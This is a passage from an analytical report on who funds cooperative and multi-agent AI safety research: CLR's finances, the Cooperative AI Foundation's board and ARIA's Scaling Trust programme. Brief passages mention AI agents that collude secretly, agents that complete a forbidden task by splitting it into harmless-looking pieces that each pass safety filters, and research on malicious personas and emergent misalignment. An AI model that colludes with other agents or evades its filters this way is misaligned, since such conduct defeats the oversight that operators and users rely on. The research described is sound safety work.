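Google DeepMind now has the most links to the foundation. Two trustees work there. Allan Dafoe chaired the board until May 2025, and Thore Graepel joined it in October 2025. Three of the foundation's seven advisers also have posts at the company, and a fourth works at OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has chaired the board since May 2025. The foundation's website lists six trustees, while Open Charities lists five, omitting Horvitz.

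These links are useful because the foundation wants AI companies to apply the research it funds, and because the companies' employees know which problems are real. But the same research may show that the companies' products are dangerous when they interact, so a trustee employed by one of them has a reason to prefer topics less likely to produce such findings. By the end of 2024 the trustees had the final say on every grant above £50,000, down from £200,000 a year earlier. Nothing in the list of awards suggests that they steer money to companies, since the recipients are universities and nonprofits, but it would be much harder to detect projects that the board had quietly discouraged.

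A subtler problem is that three of the foundation's seven advisers, Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have led projects that it funded. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, because most of the people able to judge a proposal also need grants. But it is another sign that the foundation is short of people as well as ideas.

In 2026 the foundation sought its first chief executive. Until then the managing director and the research director had led it together. In its job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (deadline 27 April), the foundation said that advanced AI agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its activities and even its idea of cooperative AI might have to change. It offered a salary of £90,000 to £140,000, the midpoint of which equals about 30 per cent of its total staff costs in 2024. The new chief executive's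 duties included "building a diversified funding base". This duty would be urgent if the four-year commitment runs from 2023 to 2026, because the last instalment would then fall due in the year of the search.

*CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would start as CEO in October. Goebelbecker had spent two years working on strategy at the UK government's AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. That experience suits an organisation that wants to expand, and Hadfield said it was time for the foundation to "accelerate and scale its efforts".

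The foundation's partners in the joint call of June 2026 are the first large funders other than Macroscopic to publicly support its work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the money is for outside researchers. It may double or triple what the field can spend, but it won't pay salaries at the foundation, which would still need a donor for those.

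## The Center on Long-Term Risk's budgets and staff

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London charity whose researchers work on reducing s-risks. It spends most of its money on its own staff and premises, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation mainly funds researchers elsewhere. In its annual reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024, CLR says that most of its research is about preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, so its accounts give a rough idea of what AI conflict research costs. They are an imperfect guide, partly because in 2024 CLR spent more on its office than on its staff.

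### From suffering to conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of a Swiss student group. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and CLR spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* (2026). It became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, moved to London in late 2019 and took its present name in 2020. CLR registered as an independent UK charity (number 1195079) in July 2021 and took over the project's equipment on 31 December. EAF continued to collect donations for CLR and make grants on its advice until EAF began to close down in 2024, so the same gift can appear in both organisations' accounts.

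CLR worries most about futures in which a large share of all sentient beings are locked into misery. In its fundraising appeal for 2023, it argues that such a lock-in would most likely involve transformative AI. Conflict could lead to deliberately inflicted suffering because threats work best when they target what the victim most wants to avoid, and the side that makes a threat may end up carrying it out.

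One early proposal from this research was the surrogate goal, a kind of safe Pareto improvement. Designers would make an AI system care about some harmless event, such as the deletion of a worthless file, as much as it cares about real harm to its owner. A blackmailer could then threaten to delete the file instead of harming the owner, and nobody would suffer if the blackmailer went ahead.

In a review of 2023, Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, wrote that another reason to study conflict is that people who fail to give a powerful AI system the right goals may still be able to influence its broad dispositions, including whether it is spiteful, and so avoid outcomes worse than extinction.

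By the end of 2020, conflict and cooperation were the first priority of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and malevolence was its second (*Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*). CLR was also considering a separate machine learning laboratory for multi-agent safety. But it probably did more for the field by advising Macroscopic, which then had about $45 million for reducing s-risks (*Fundraiser 2020*). Macroscopic's $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million for the Carnegie Mellon laboratory were both based partly on CLR's recommendations (*Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*). Together, these sums were about ten times CLR's 2021 budget.

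### Plans and outcomes

The table lists budgets separately from recorded spending and gives each figure in its original currency. A dash marks a missing figure. Percentages are shares of CLR's income.

| Year | Planned budget | Actual expenditure | Staff | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | About 10 FTE at year end | Individuals; Macroscopic |
| 2021 | $1.83 million | – | About 14 FTE at year end | Macroscopic |
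| 2022 | £1.95 million, plus £150,000 for grants from the CLR Fund | £1.72 million (7 July 2021 to 31 December 2022) | Average of 9 FTE over the same period | Related parties, 81% |
| 2023 | £1.83 million, plus £150,000 for the CLR Fund | £2.01 million | Average of 12.7 FTE | Related parties, 54% |
| 2024 | £2.26 million (median) or £2.97 million (full), without the CLR Fund | £2.36 million | Average of 17 FTE | Related parties, 20%; other foundations |
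| 2025 | – | – | – | Include the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2026 | $400,000 sought towards a target budget | – | Three to five new posts planned | Individuals; Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving and other foundations |

CLR has no separate charity accounts for 2020 and 2021 because it was still part of EAF. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* ends with 2024. It labels the first period as the year to 31 December 2022, although CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) covers almost eighteen months. The budgets for 2022 and 2023 leave out anything EAF expected to spend on CLR's behalf.

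Open Charities' *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* lists 15 employees, then 13, then 17, but the 15 is a headcount, while the other two figures count part-timers pro rata. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) revises the 15 to 9 on the pro rata basis, which is misleadingly low because it is an average over eighteen months. If the charity had almost no employees before the handover in December 2021, it averaged about 13.5 during 2022. Staffing would then have fallen slightly in 2023, although the published averages show it growing by 40 per cent.

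The rise to 17 staff in 2024 is also doubtful. Staff costs fell from £937,419 to £856,649 that year, so the average cost per person dropped from about £74,000 to £50,000. The number of employees earning £60,000 or more fell from nine to five. The extra people were probably junior or temporary, and may include the year's ten summer fellows, who worked at CLR for two months.

The share of CLR's income from related parties fell from 81 to 20 per cent. The accounts don't name these parties, but Macroscopic was probably one of them, because its co-founder, Ruairi Donnelly, chaired CLR's board until July 2023. CLR may have stopped classing Macroscopic's gifts as related-party income after Donnelly left, which would explain part of the fall. CLR may also have found new donors.

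### The shortfall of 2023

CLR blamed its shortage of money on unnamed "recent events". It made the appeal around the end of 2022, just after FTX collapsed and left Macroscopic's wealth in doubt. The collapse is by far the most likely cause, since related parties had supplied four-fifths of CLR's income.

The charity's accounts for the same period show a surplus of £1.65 million, but about £570,000 of that was the value of CLR's office improvements and equipment, and another £119,000 could be used only for CLR Fund grants. The remaining £966,000 would have lasted about six months at the rate of spending planned for 2023. CLR gave the same figure in its appeal, after it had made cuts.

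CLR said it had cut its original 2023 budget by 30 per cent. If the published budget is the reduced one, the original was about £2.6 million. But the published 2023 budget was only 6 per cent below the published budget for 2022, or 13 per cent below if depreciation is left out.

| Planned item | Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget*, 2022 | Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross salaries | £1,068,070 | £718,366 |
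| Employer pension contributions | £79,572 | £5,874 |
| Travel and accommodation | £104,300 | £25,000 |
| Research contractors | £51,279 | £0 |
| Events | £20,100 | £0 |
| Rent | £171,544 | £365,000 |
| Energy and utilities | £20,445 | £76,000 |
| Depreciation of building improvements | £8,000 | £130,000 |

Staff took voluntary pay cuts, and the salary budget fell by £350,000. The larger office added about £390,000 in rent, running costs and depreciation, which more than offset the saving.

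The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked for at least $750,000, which would have given it nine months of reserves, and ideally $2.17 million, which would have given it twelve. Its *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists 19 donations totaling about $1.5 million. Two anonymous gifts, of $1 million and €387,000, made up more than 90% of that. CLR's income for 2023 was £3.04 million, and it ended the year with a surplus of about £1 million. It also spent £129,000 more on staff than it had planned, so it probably reversed some of the cuts.

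### An expensive office

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had spent £567,000 on building improvements by the end of 2022. It soon decided to leave the premises at the end of 2024, so it had to write off the improvements over two years. According to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), it spent £602,000 on rent and maintenance in 2024, wrote off £277,000 of improvements and furniture, and set aside a further £115,000 to restore the building. Together these came to about £994,000, or 42 per cent of the year's spending, compared with 36 per cent for staff.

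Excluding grants from the CLR Fund, CLR spent £2.22 million in 2024, close to the £2.26 million in the median version of its *Budget*. But it spent a third less than the £1.26 million budgeted for employees, and spending on the office made up the difference. Total expenditure is therefore a misleading measure of CLR's research, because it rose by 17 per cent in 2024 while spending on researchers and other staff fell by 9 per cent.

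The move has made CLR much cheaper to run. At the end of 2024 it owed £57,600 in future rent, down from £417,000 a year earlier. It held enough money for about fifteen months at its usual rate of spending, so, like the Cooperative AI Foundation, it had a greater shortage of staff than of money. When asked in 2023 whether talent or funding was the tighter constraint on reducing s-risks, Clifton said both were important.

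### The CLR Fund

CLR also makes small grants to outside researchers from the CLR Fund, which it keeps separate from its running costs. For several years EAF made many of these grants on CLR's recommendation, so the UK accounts alone understate the total.

| Period | Awards by the UK charity | Awards by EAF on CLR's advice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | None | 9, worth $304,350 |
| 2023 | 3, worth £31,533 | 4, worth £63,900 |
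| 2024 | 3, worth £128,874 | 4, worth £9,724 |

These 23 awards totalled a little under £500,000, an average of around £21,000 each. Many went to individuals for living costs, tuition or a few months of research, and only some concerned AI conflict. Three of the Fund's six grants in 2021 paid for Samuel Martin to connect multi-agent safety with scenarios of existential catastrophe, for Nisan Stiennon to study what it means for agents to cooperate, and for research at the University of Michigan on the game theory of simulated agents.

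CLR listed ten grants for 2022, and only one was explicitly about AI conflict. It extended Martin's funding by six months to examine whether reducing conflict is redundant with ordinary alignment work, the question Critch and Christiano disagreed about in 2020. The other recipients studied subjects such as simplicity bias in neural networks, the ethics of spreading life through space, and wild animal suffering. A 2023 grant paid for an academic working on cooperative AI to take time away from teaching, and a 2024 grant covered living expenses for an independent researcher on safe Pareto improvements. The Fund is best understood as support for people interested in s-risks, some of whom work on conflict, so its whole total shouldn't count as AI conflict funding.

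### Departures and new leaders

CLR has lost senior people often for an organisation of its size. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its three lead researchers, left for OpenAI in 2022. In 2023 three employees left and two joined, and Clifton took sole charge that August. A senior manager left in June 2024, and their successor left that December. CLR also had to scale back its events and its advising of newcomers because staff who did that work left.

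Clifton stepped down in January 2025 and became an adviser. Two existing employees took over, Tristan Cook as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

Cook and Taylor both first came to CLR as summer fellows, so the fellowship is an important source of staff. The program took nine or more people every summer from 2020 to 2024 but only four in 2025, despite a record number of applications. CLR says it kept the group small to protect the quality of mentoring and hire selectively. It then recruited one of the four, Daniel Tan, to its empirical team. If many able people are applying, the shortage is of experienced researchers to supervise them, and more money would fix that only slowly.

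CLR sought $400,000 for 2026 to reach its target budget while keeping twelve months of reserves. It planned to spend the money on one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing. At CLR's average staff cost in 2023, three to five people would cost roughly $280,000 to $470,000 a year, so the appeal would fund the new posts for about a year. CLR's transparency page, updated in October 2026, lists no budget for that year. CLR names Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded it $200,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*.

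### How much of the work still concerns conflict

At the end of 2022, seven of CLR's nine researchers belonged to its group on the causes of conflict. If overheads are divided in proportion to researchers, about £1.3 million of the £1.72 million of spending in CLR's first accounts went to work on AI conflict. This is an upper estimate, because CLR's events and career advice covered s-risks in general, and some members of the group spent part of their time on other questions.

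The agenda has changed since then. CLR's 2024 accounts include plans for 2025 that prioritized language models and the conditions under which attempts to reduce s-risks might backfire. Its review of 2025 divides the research into three streams. The first studies undesirable "personas" in language models, or characters a model can take on, such as a malicious one. The second combines safe Pareto improvements with acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. The third is about when to act on s-risks at all.

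The Center on Long-Term Risk studies personas because it believes that a malicious persona is an especially worrying alignment failure for anyone concerned with s-risks, and that personas are a useful way to think about how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. Much of this research is on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally.

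There is a real link to conflict through spite. In the earlier example of two countries, each gained 15 by accepting a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose that each country also values every unit its rival loses at s units of its own. Peace now saves it 15 but also spares its rival a loss of 15, so its gain from peace is

15 − 15s = 15(1 − s).

The gain disappears when s reaches 1. If s is above 1 for both countries, no division of the territory can leave both better off than war. A safe Pareto improvement would need some other way to satisfy two parties that each care more about hurting the other than about helping themselves.

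CLR has studied how training might make an AI system spiteful, with grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. The project uses constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A system trained only on these games earns the same reward whether it has learned to help itself or to harm its opponent, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would act spitefully in other settings.

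Most of CLR's persona research belongs with work on the safety of individual models, not with multi-agent or conflict research. A typical experiment on emergent misalignment trains one model and then asks it questions, with no second AI system and no bargaining. CLR's stated reasons for the research concern suffering and generalisation, and both would apply in a world with a single AI system. It is also hard to call the subject neglected now that, as CLR notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have followed up the original findings. Some of the persona research may still be more valuable than CLR's conflict research.

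A reasonable estimate is that a quarter to a half of CLR's research in 2025 was on AI conflict, compared with more than three-quarters in 2022. If the three streams took equal time, the one on safe Pareto improvements and acausal trade would account for a third of the research. Including the spite project raises the share on conflict, and excluding the acausal work that has little to do with threats lowers it. The estimate is rough because CLR doesn't publish how its researchers divide their time and keeps much of their work private, partly because it fears that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm.

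CLR still says that its research is primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation among powerful AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate unless the persona work counts as part of that research. In 2026, it plans to keep working on safe Pareto improvements by turning its ideas into concrete requests to AI companies. But it hoped to use the $400,000 to hire one to three researchers to work on personas and one to work on when to intervene, with none specifically for safe Pareto improvements.

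## Grants and calls for proposals from foundations and governments

Macroscopic Ventures provided almost all of the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding up to 2024. Larger funders entered the field in 2026. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting nearly £50 million into a programme on AI agents that interact with one another. In June, ARIA, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation jointly offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Most of this money seems likely to go to security, cryptography and monitoring large groups of agents, and little to studying threats and failed bargaining.

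### The joint call of June 2026

The partners announced their call on 11 June, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Researchers could request up to $300,000 for an exploratory project or $300,000 to $1 million for a more ambitious one, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Either kind could last one or two years. At the maximum award, the money would cover ten large projects or 33 small ones. The foundation's own open call in 2024 had funded three projects.

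The partners haven't published how much each is contributing. One or more partners may fund a given project, and each may attach its own conditions. Schmidt Sciences, which runs the application process, limits overheads on the projects it funds to 10 per cent of the award.

Without a breakdown of the call for proposals' funding by contributor, it is easy to count some of the money twice. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the call also advances ARIA's £50 million programme, so ARIA may be paying its share from that budget. If the Cooperative AI Foundation is also contributing, its share probably comes from the $15 million that Macroscopic promised in 2021.

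Applications closed in early August, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expected to announce the winners in the autumn. The partners don't appear to have announced them by early December. The $10 million is therefore still a commitment, and the partners may award less because they offered "up to" that amount.

### What the call will pay for

The first of the research agenda's four areas is sandboxes and testbeds, which are simulated worlds where researchers can watch many agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners treat the lack of good testbeds as the first bottleneck, because researchers need somewhere to test methods for controlling groups of agents before they can compare them. Earlier experiments mostly used stylised games and simple simulated societies. The partners want agents built on the most advanced models, with realistic tools, memories and budgets, interacting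 over long periods.

Such experiments could be very expensive. If each step costs one cent, a run with 1,000 agents taking 1,000 steps each would cost $10,000, and a hundred runs would use up the largest grant on offer. The partners therefore invite research on whether smaller models can stand in for the advanced ones. A smaller model is only a useful substitute if it fails in the same ways as the advanced one, and checking that requires at least some of the expensive runs.

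The second area, the science of agent networks, covers how the properties of individual agents shape the behavior of a whole population. The partners are particularly interested in groups with goals or abilities that no member has alone. For example, a group might complete a forbidden task by splitting it into pieces that each look harmless, even though every agent's safety filter works as designed.

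The third area covers the infrastructure that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. Methods that work for people may not work for agents. For example, an owner can delete an agent that has a bad reputation and start a fresh copy. The fourth area is oversight, which includes detecting secret coordination, tracing a failure back to the agent that caused it, and "circuit breakers" that steady a volatile network.

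The last three areas contain thirteen specific topics, about three of which directly concern conflict or cooperation between agents. One is how each agent's willingness to cooperate affects the whole system, and another is how to design rules and information that encourage cooperation. The third, which is the closest to Clifton's 2020 agenda, is how agents can make credible commitments when no outside authority will enforce them. For instance, an agent could hand the decision to a sub-agent whose code the other side can check.

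For example, two companies might have a deal that each would profit from breaking, although both do worse if both break it. Each hands its decision to a short program that keeps the deal if the other side's program is an exact copy of itself, and breaks it otherwise. If both companies submit this program, both keep the deal. Neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other side's program would detect the difference and break the deal. This version is fragile because two programs with the same purpose but different wording would not count as copies.

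### What it won't pay for

The call also lists ten exclusions. Several cover work that has other funding or isn't mainly about safety: single-agent safety, commercial products, research that mostly makes AI systems more capable, and routine reuse of existing tools such as blockchain identities. The partners also exclude solutions that need one operator to control every agent, because no such operator exists when the agents belong to different companies. They exclude research on unequal access to agents and the use of AI to help people cooperate, which Dafoe and colleagues included in their definition of cooperative AI.

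The other three exclusions would rule out a good deal of AI conflict research. The partners won't fund purely conceptual work with no plausible route to a technical result. They also won't fund work on toy systems, such as repeated matrix games, unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the findings to realistic agents, or methods for training an agent to be more cooperative if the researchers test the agent only alone or in pairs.

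The game of Chicken is a toy system in this sense, and most of the theory of safe Pareto improvements is conceptual. A researcher could still propose to build a safe Pareto improvement into real AI agents, but would have to test it on more than two of them. This requirement is odd for conflict research, because the worst conflict that Clifton's agenda considers could well be between two very powerful systems. A training method that stopped them from fighting would be worth having even if nobody had tested it on a large group of agents.

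There are still good reasons for the exclusions. Results from matrix games may not carry over to agents that talk, use tools and remember past dealings. A precise list should also prevent some irrelevant applications like those the Cooperative AI Foundation received in 2024. But the exclusions place the field's largest call so far mainly in the middle circle, the safety of interacting agents in general.

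### Would companies do it anyway?

The partners argue for philanthropy on the grounds that market forces will leave some problems unsolved, and they develop this argument most fully for infrastructure. Protocols such as A2A, which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents communicate, are spreading fast, and the partners think such protocols tend to be designed with usefulness ahead of security. Companies adopt whatever protocol other companies already use, so an insecure one may soon be too entrenched to replace. The partners would therefore rather fund people to test and strengthen existing protocols than to invent new ones.

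Suppose ten companies share a protocol, and a thorough security test of it costs $1 million. The test would save each company $300,000, or $3 million in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. They could split the bill, though each would prefer that the other nine pay.

The argument for a grant is weaker when one company has much more at stake than the rest. If A2A became important enough to Google's business, Google would have reason to pay for the test on its own, and a grant would only save it the expense. The case for philanthropy is stronger for work on detecting collusion, because companies profit when their agents learn to keep prices high and so have no reason to fund that work themselves.

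### Scaling Trust

*Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes ARIA, which is about three years old, as modelled on DARPA, the American military research agency, but with a civilian purpose. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives the programme's budget as £49.8 million (about $65 million at $1.30 to the pound), more than four times what Macroscopic promised the Cooperative AI Foundation.

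The programme aims to build tools that let agents deal safely with strangers while respecting their users' wishes. ARIA divides this into four steps. For example, a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier first turns its user's vague wishes into a precise policy, such as never revealing the highest price the company would pay. It then negotiates with the supplier's agent until they have a policy that both can accept. Next, a "security reasoner" designs a protocol, often using cryptography, to implement this shared policy. Finally, the agent produces a short report to show that everything ran as agreed.

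ARIA expected to concentrate on the negotiation and security-reasoning steps. Its plans for "negotiation safety" focus on stopping the other side from tricking or persuading an agent into abandoning its user's goals and making a bad deal. AI conflict research is mainly concerned with a different failure, in which agents make no deal and then hurt each other.

The work has three tracks. Track 1 is a public competition called the Arena, Track 2 funds open-source tools, and Track 3 funds fundamental research.

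### A competition for agents

Anybody in the world can enter the Arena, which has an initial prize pool of £8 million. In each challenge, several agents meet, each with a task to complete and a security policy to obey, such as not leaking data. They score points for doing both. Other entrants, called red teams, try only to make those agents break their policies. In a more recent description, ARIA says that some teams will compete to run successful organisations.

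ARIA planned to set aside £250,000 each quarter for individual challenges in its competition, plus a £1 million grand prize each season. If a season lasts a quarter, as its roadmap suggests, the prizes would cost £1.25 million a quarter and the pool would last a little over six quarters. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the agency first planned to launch the competition in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects it to open in early 2027. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are helping ARIA build it.

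The scoring doesn't measure how well the other side does, which is a gap for conflict research. In the example of the two agents competing for a delivery slot at a port, an agent that always holds firm against one that gives way completes its task and leaks nothing, so it would get full marks. With the payoffs used earlier, holding firm is the better choice as long as fewer than one opponent in ten does the same. A competition full of accommodating agents could therefore reward stubborn ones, at least until there were enough of them to lower each other's scores. ARIA plans secondary scores for cost and for performance across different challenges, and it could fairly easily add one for the combined result of all the agents involved.

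### What the first teams are working on

ARIA's *Funded projects* names seven Track 2 projects and describes two Track 3 teams. The table sorts them by whether they study strategic conflict or cooperation.

| Project | Lead organisation | Main subject | Strategic conflict or cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | Institute for Decentralized AI | Automatic design of rules for interaction | Yes |
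| Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) | University of Cambridge and SINE Foundation | Cryptographic proof of claims about the physical world | Partly |
| Project HAMMER | Multiscalar Intelligence | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agentic Security Reasoner | University of Edinburgh | Security of multi-agent protocols | No |
| ProtoSage and ProtoBench | RDI Foundation | Auditing cryptographic protocols | No |
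| Physical Watermarking | University of Cambridge | Certifying the behaviour of robots | No |
| Manufacturing Grounding | Matta | Trustworthy data from factories | No |
| First theory team | – | Building confidentiality into AI | No |
| Second theory team | – | AI models that prove their answers correct | No |

Only one of the nine projects is mainly about strategy, and six are about security, cryptography or data. Most of these classifications are based on the projects' titles, so fuller descriptions could change one or two.

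Samuele Marro, who leads Dovetail, had already done a short exploratory project for ARIA. According to ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro's team studied whether agents could design, negotiate and follow their own game-theoretic rules. The team works on contracts between language-model agents that don't trust each other. Dovetail's title suggests that it will continue in that direction. If it does, it belongs among the projects most central to this report's subject.

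Marro's exploratory project was one of fourteen that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. Only two of them, Marro's and one by Davide Crapis on adversarial games, have titles that refer to games or mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested players produce a good result. Crapis now leads Project HAMMER, so HAMMER may have some strategic content too. Kleppmann also led an exploratory project, so three of the seven Track 2 projects went to people whom ARIA had already funded to help shape the programme.

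ARIA had expected to fund four to six tooling teams and found more. Fundamental research has started more slowly, with two teams, although ARIA wanted three research centres and another four to twelve teams. It describes the first group as a starting point and has opened a rolling call for more, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the next batch, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The slow start may be deliberate. It may also reflect a shortage of suitable theorists, which the Cooperative AI Foundation ran into in 2024.

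### How cryptography could prevent a war

Kleppmann reports that CCTI received £2.4 million. This is about 5 per cent of the programme's budget and more than ARIA's stated limit of £2 million for a Track 2 project. The centre aims to let an agent prove that it is telling the truth without revealing its owner's secrets.

Kleppmann gives the example of a company that says its steel is low-carbon. A buyer can't reliably tell this from the metal, but the company could use its bank records to prove that it bought green hydrogen and renewable electricity and didn't buy coke, a fuel made from coal. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, would keep the bank records private. The company would also have to prove that it wasn't reselling dirtier steel made by someone else.

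Most of this work applies cryptography to supply chains. But the team is also developing game-theoretic models of how much evidence two agents need before they can agree, and it plans to test whether cryptographic proofs help distrustful language-model agents reach agreements. This part is relevant to conflict because private information is one of Fearon's explanations for war.

The earlier example of two countries can show why. The territory is worth 100, and each country loses 15 by fighting. Country A usually has a 0.6 chance of winning, but one time in four it has a secret weapon that raises the chance to 0.9. War is therefore worth 45 to A without the weapon and 75 with it, and A accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as war. B doesn't know whether A has the weapon and can make only one offer.

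| B's offer to A | If A is ordinary (3 in 4) | If A is strong (1 in 4) | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | A accepts, B keeps 25 | A accepts, B keeps 25 | 25 |
| 45 | A accepts, B keeps 55 | A fights, B gets −5 | 40 |

B does better on average by offering 45, so it rationally runs a one-in-four risk of war. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because an ordinary A would announce the same thing. It also doesn't want to show B the weapon, since B might find a defence. But if a strong A could prove that its chance of winning was 0.9 without revealing the weapon, B would offer 75 to a strong A and 45 to an ordinary one. There would be no wars, B's average payoff would rise from 40 to 47.5, and A would be no worse off.

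Extending CCTI's proofs from steel to secret weapons would take much more work. The proofs start from records signed by a trustworthy party such as a bank, and no bank records a country's chance of winning a war. Cryptography could also worsen conflict by making threats as credible as promises. Somebody would have to study which kinds of proof help and which do harm. That would be AI conflict research, which isn't CCTI's stated aim, so the centre belongs in the middle circle.

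The programme as a whole falls between the middle and outer circles. ARIA presents it partly as a response to worries about the safety of agents, but many of the benefits promised in ARIA's *Scaling Trust* are economic, such as a large cut in the cost of finding trading partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. If the programme succeeds, companies will probably have their agents bargain much more. Critch worries that multi-agent research might endanger people by making machines better at coordinating, and that worry applies to this programme more than to anything else funded so far.

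### Funders of AI safety in general

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Its managers called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. None of these topics is multi-agent safety, but two of the eleven winners study it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Institute for Decentralized AI, which also leads Dovetail, is studying how to oversee networks of agents. The University of Toronto is studying how language-model agents punish each other for breaking rules. The Toronto project arguably counts as core multi-agent safety research, because punishment is one of the main ways groups sustain cooperation.

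The eleven grants were probably announced in the second half of 2025 and totaled a little over $5 million. If their grants were average in size, the two multi-agent projects received about $900,000 together. The fund supported up to one in ten of the more than 100 proposals it received, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 call. The fund had asked for narrower topics, which may have raised the success rate, and it also drew on larger and better-established research communities.

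The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project has since made its first 60 awards and raised its total support for alignment research to £27 million. The institute defines alignment as making AI follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. That definition mainly covers the single-system problem that Critch and Krueger thought was getting too much of the attention in 2020, although some of the 60 projects may involve several agents.

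Scaling Trust has almost twice as much money as the Alignment Project, but much of Scaling Trust is cryptography, and the government also funds alignment work outside the Alignment Project. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Britain now spends more on multi-agent safety than on alignment.

### The funders side by side

In the table, (a), (b) and (c) stand for the inner, middle and outer circles. The table leaves out the Cooperative AI Foundation's own grants because they come from Macroscopic's $15 million.

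| Year | Funder | Recipient or programme | Circle | Committed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Macroscopic Ventures | Cooperative AI Foundation | (a) and (b) | $15 million | – |
| 2021 | Macroscopic Ventures | Carnegie Mellon laboratory | (a) | $3 million | – |
| 2021–2024 | CLR Fund and Effective Altruism Foundation | 23 small awards on s-risks | (a), for a minority | – | Just under £500,000 |
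| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Center on Long-Term Risk | (a), in part | – | $200,000 |
| 2025 (probably) | AI Safety Fund | Two of eleven projects | (a) and (b) | – | About $900,000 (estimate) |
| 2026 | ARIA | Scaling Trust | Mostly (b) and (c) | £49.8 million | £2.4 million to CCTI; other amounts unknown |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org | Joint call | Mostly (b) | Up to $10 million | None announced |

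The commitments total about $93 million, or somewhat less if part of the joint call's money comes from ARIA's programme or Macroscopic's pledge. ARIA accounts for about 70 per cent of this. Within the inner circle, Macroscopic's $18 million from 2021 is still by far the largest sum, though not all of it went to conflict or cooperation between AI systems. The identifiable awards since then, including Dovetail, the Toronto project and the relevant part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant, probably come to a few million dollars at most.

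The table doesn't cover the full grant records of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute or the US National Science Foundation, so it can't show how much they gave in total. At least three of them (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute) have funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. Including the National Science Foundation's full records could change the outer circle's total considerably, because the agency funds much of American computer science.

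### What grant databases miss

Even a complete search of those records would give an imperfect total, because project titles are a poor guide to content. The name "Project HAMMER" doesn't show whether the project concerns conflict. A search for "multi-agent" would return many projects on robot teams, and a search for "conflict" would miss the Toronto project, whose title refers to "sanctioning".

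Grant amounts are often missing or easy to misread. ARIA's list of projects doesn't show the size of CCTI's grant, so the figure of £2.4 million comes from the recipients. Kleppmann announced the grant in October 2026, and CCTI announced the same grant in November on its website, in *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*. The University of Cambridge shares the money with a charity, a research group and a startup, so a database that listed only the university would probably credit it with the full amount.

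Prizes are even harder to count. Suppose fifty teams each spend £50,000 preparing for an Arena season with a £1 million grand prize. Together they spend £2.5 million, but the public record shows only a single payment to the winner. The companies that build the Arena may be paid through contracts, which a list of research grants would omit.

General support grants, by contrast, can make the field look better funded than it is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $200,000 to an organisation that devotes perhaps a quarter to a half of its research effort to AI conflict, so the grant paid for between $50,000 and $100,000 of conflict research, before subtracting overheads. Databases also leave out salaries that companies and universities pay to their own researchers. If a professor spends a year studying threats between AI agents without applying for a grant, that work doesn't appear in the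 field's recorded funding.

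## University labs and training programmes

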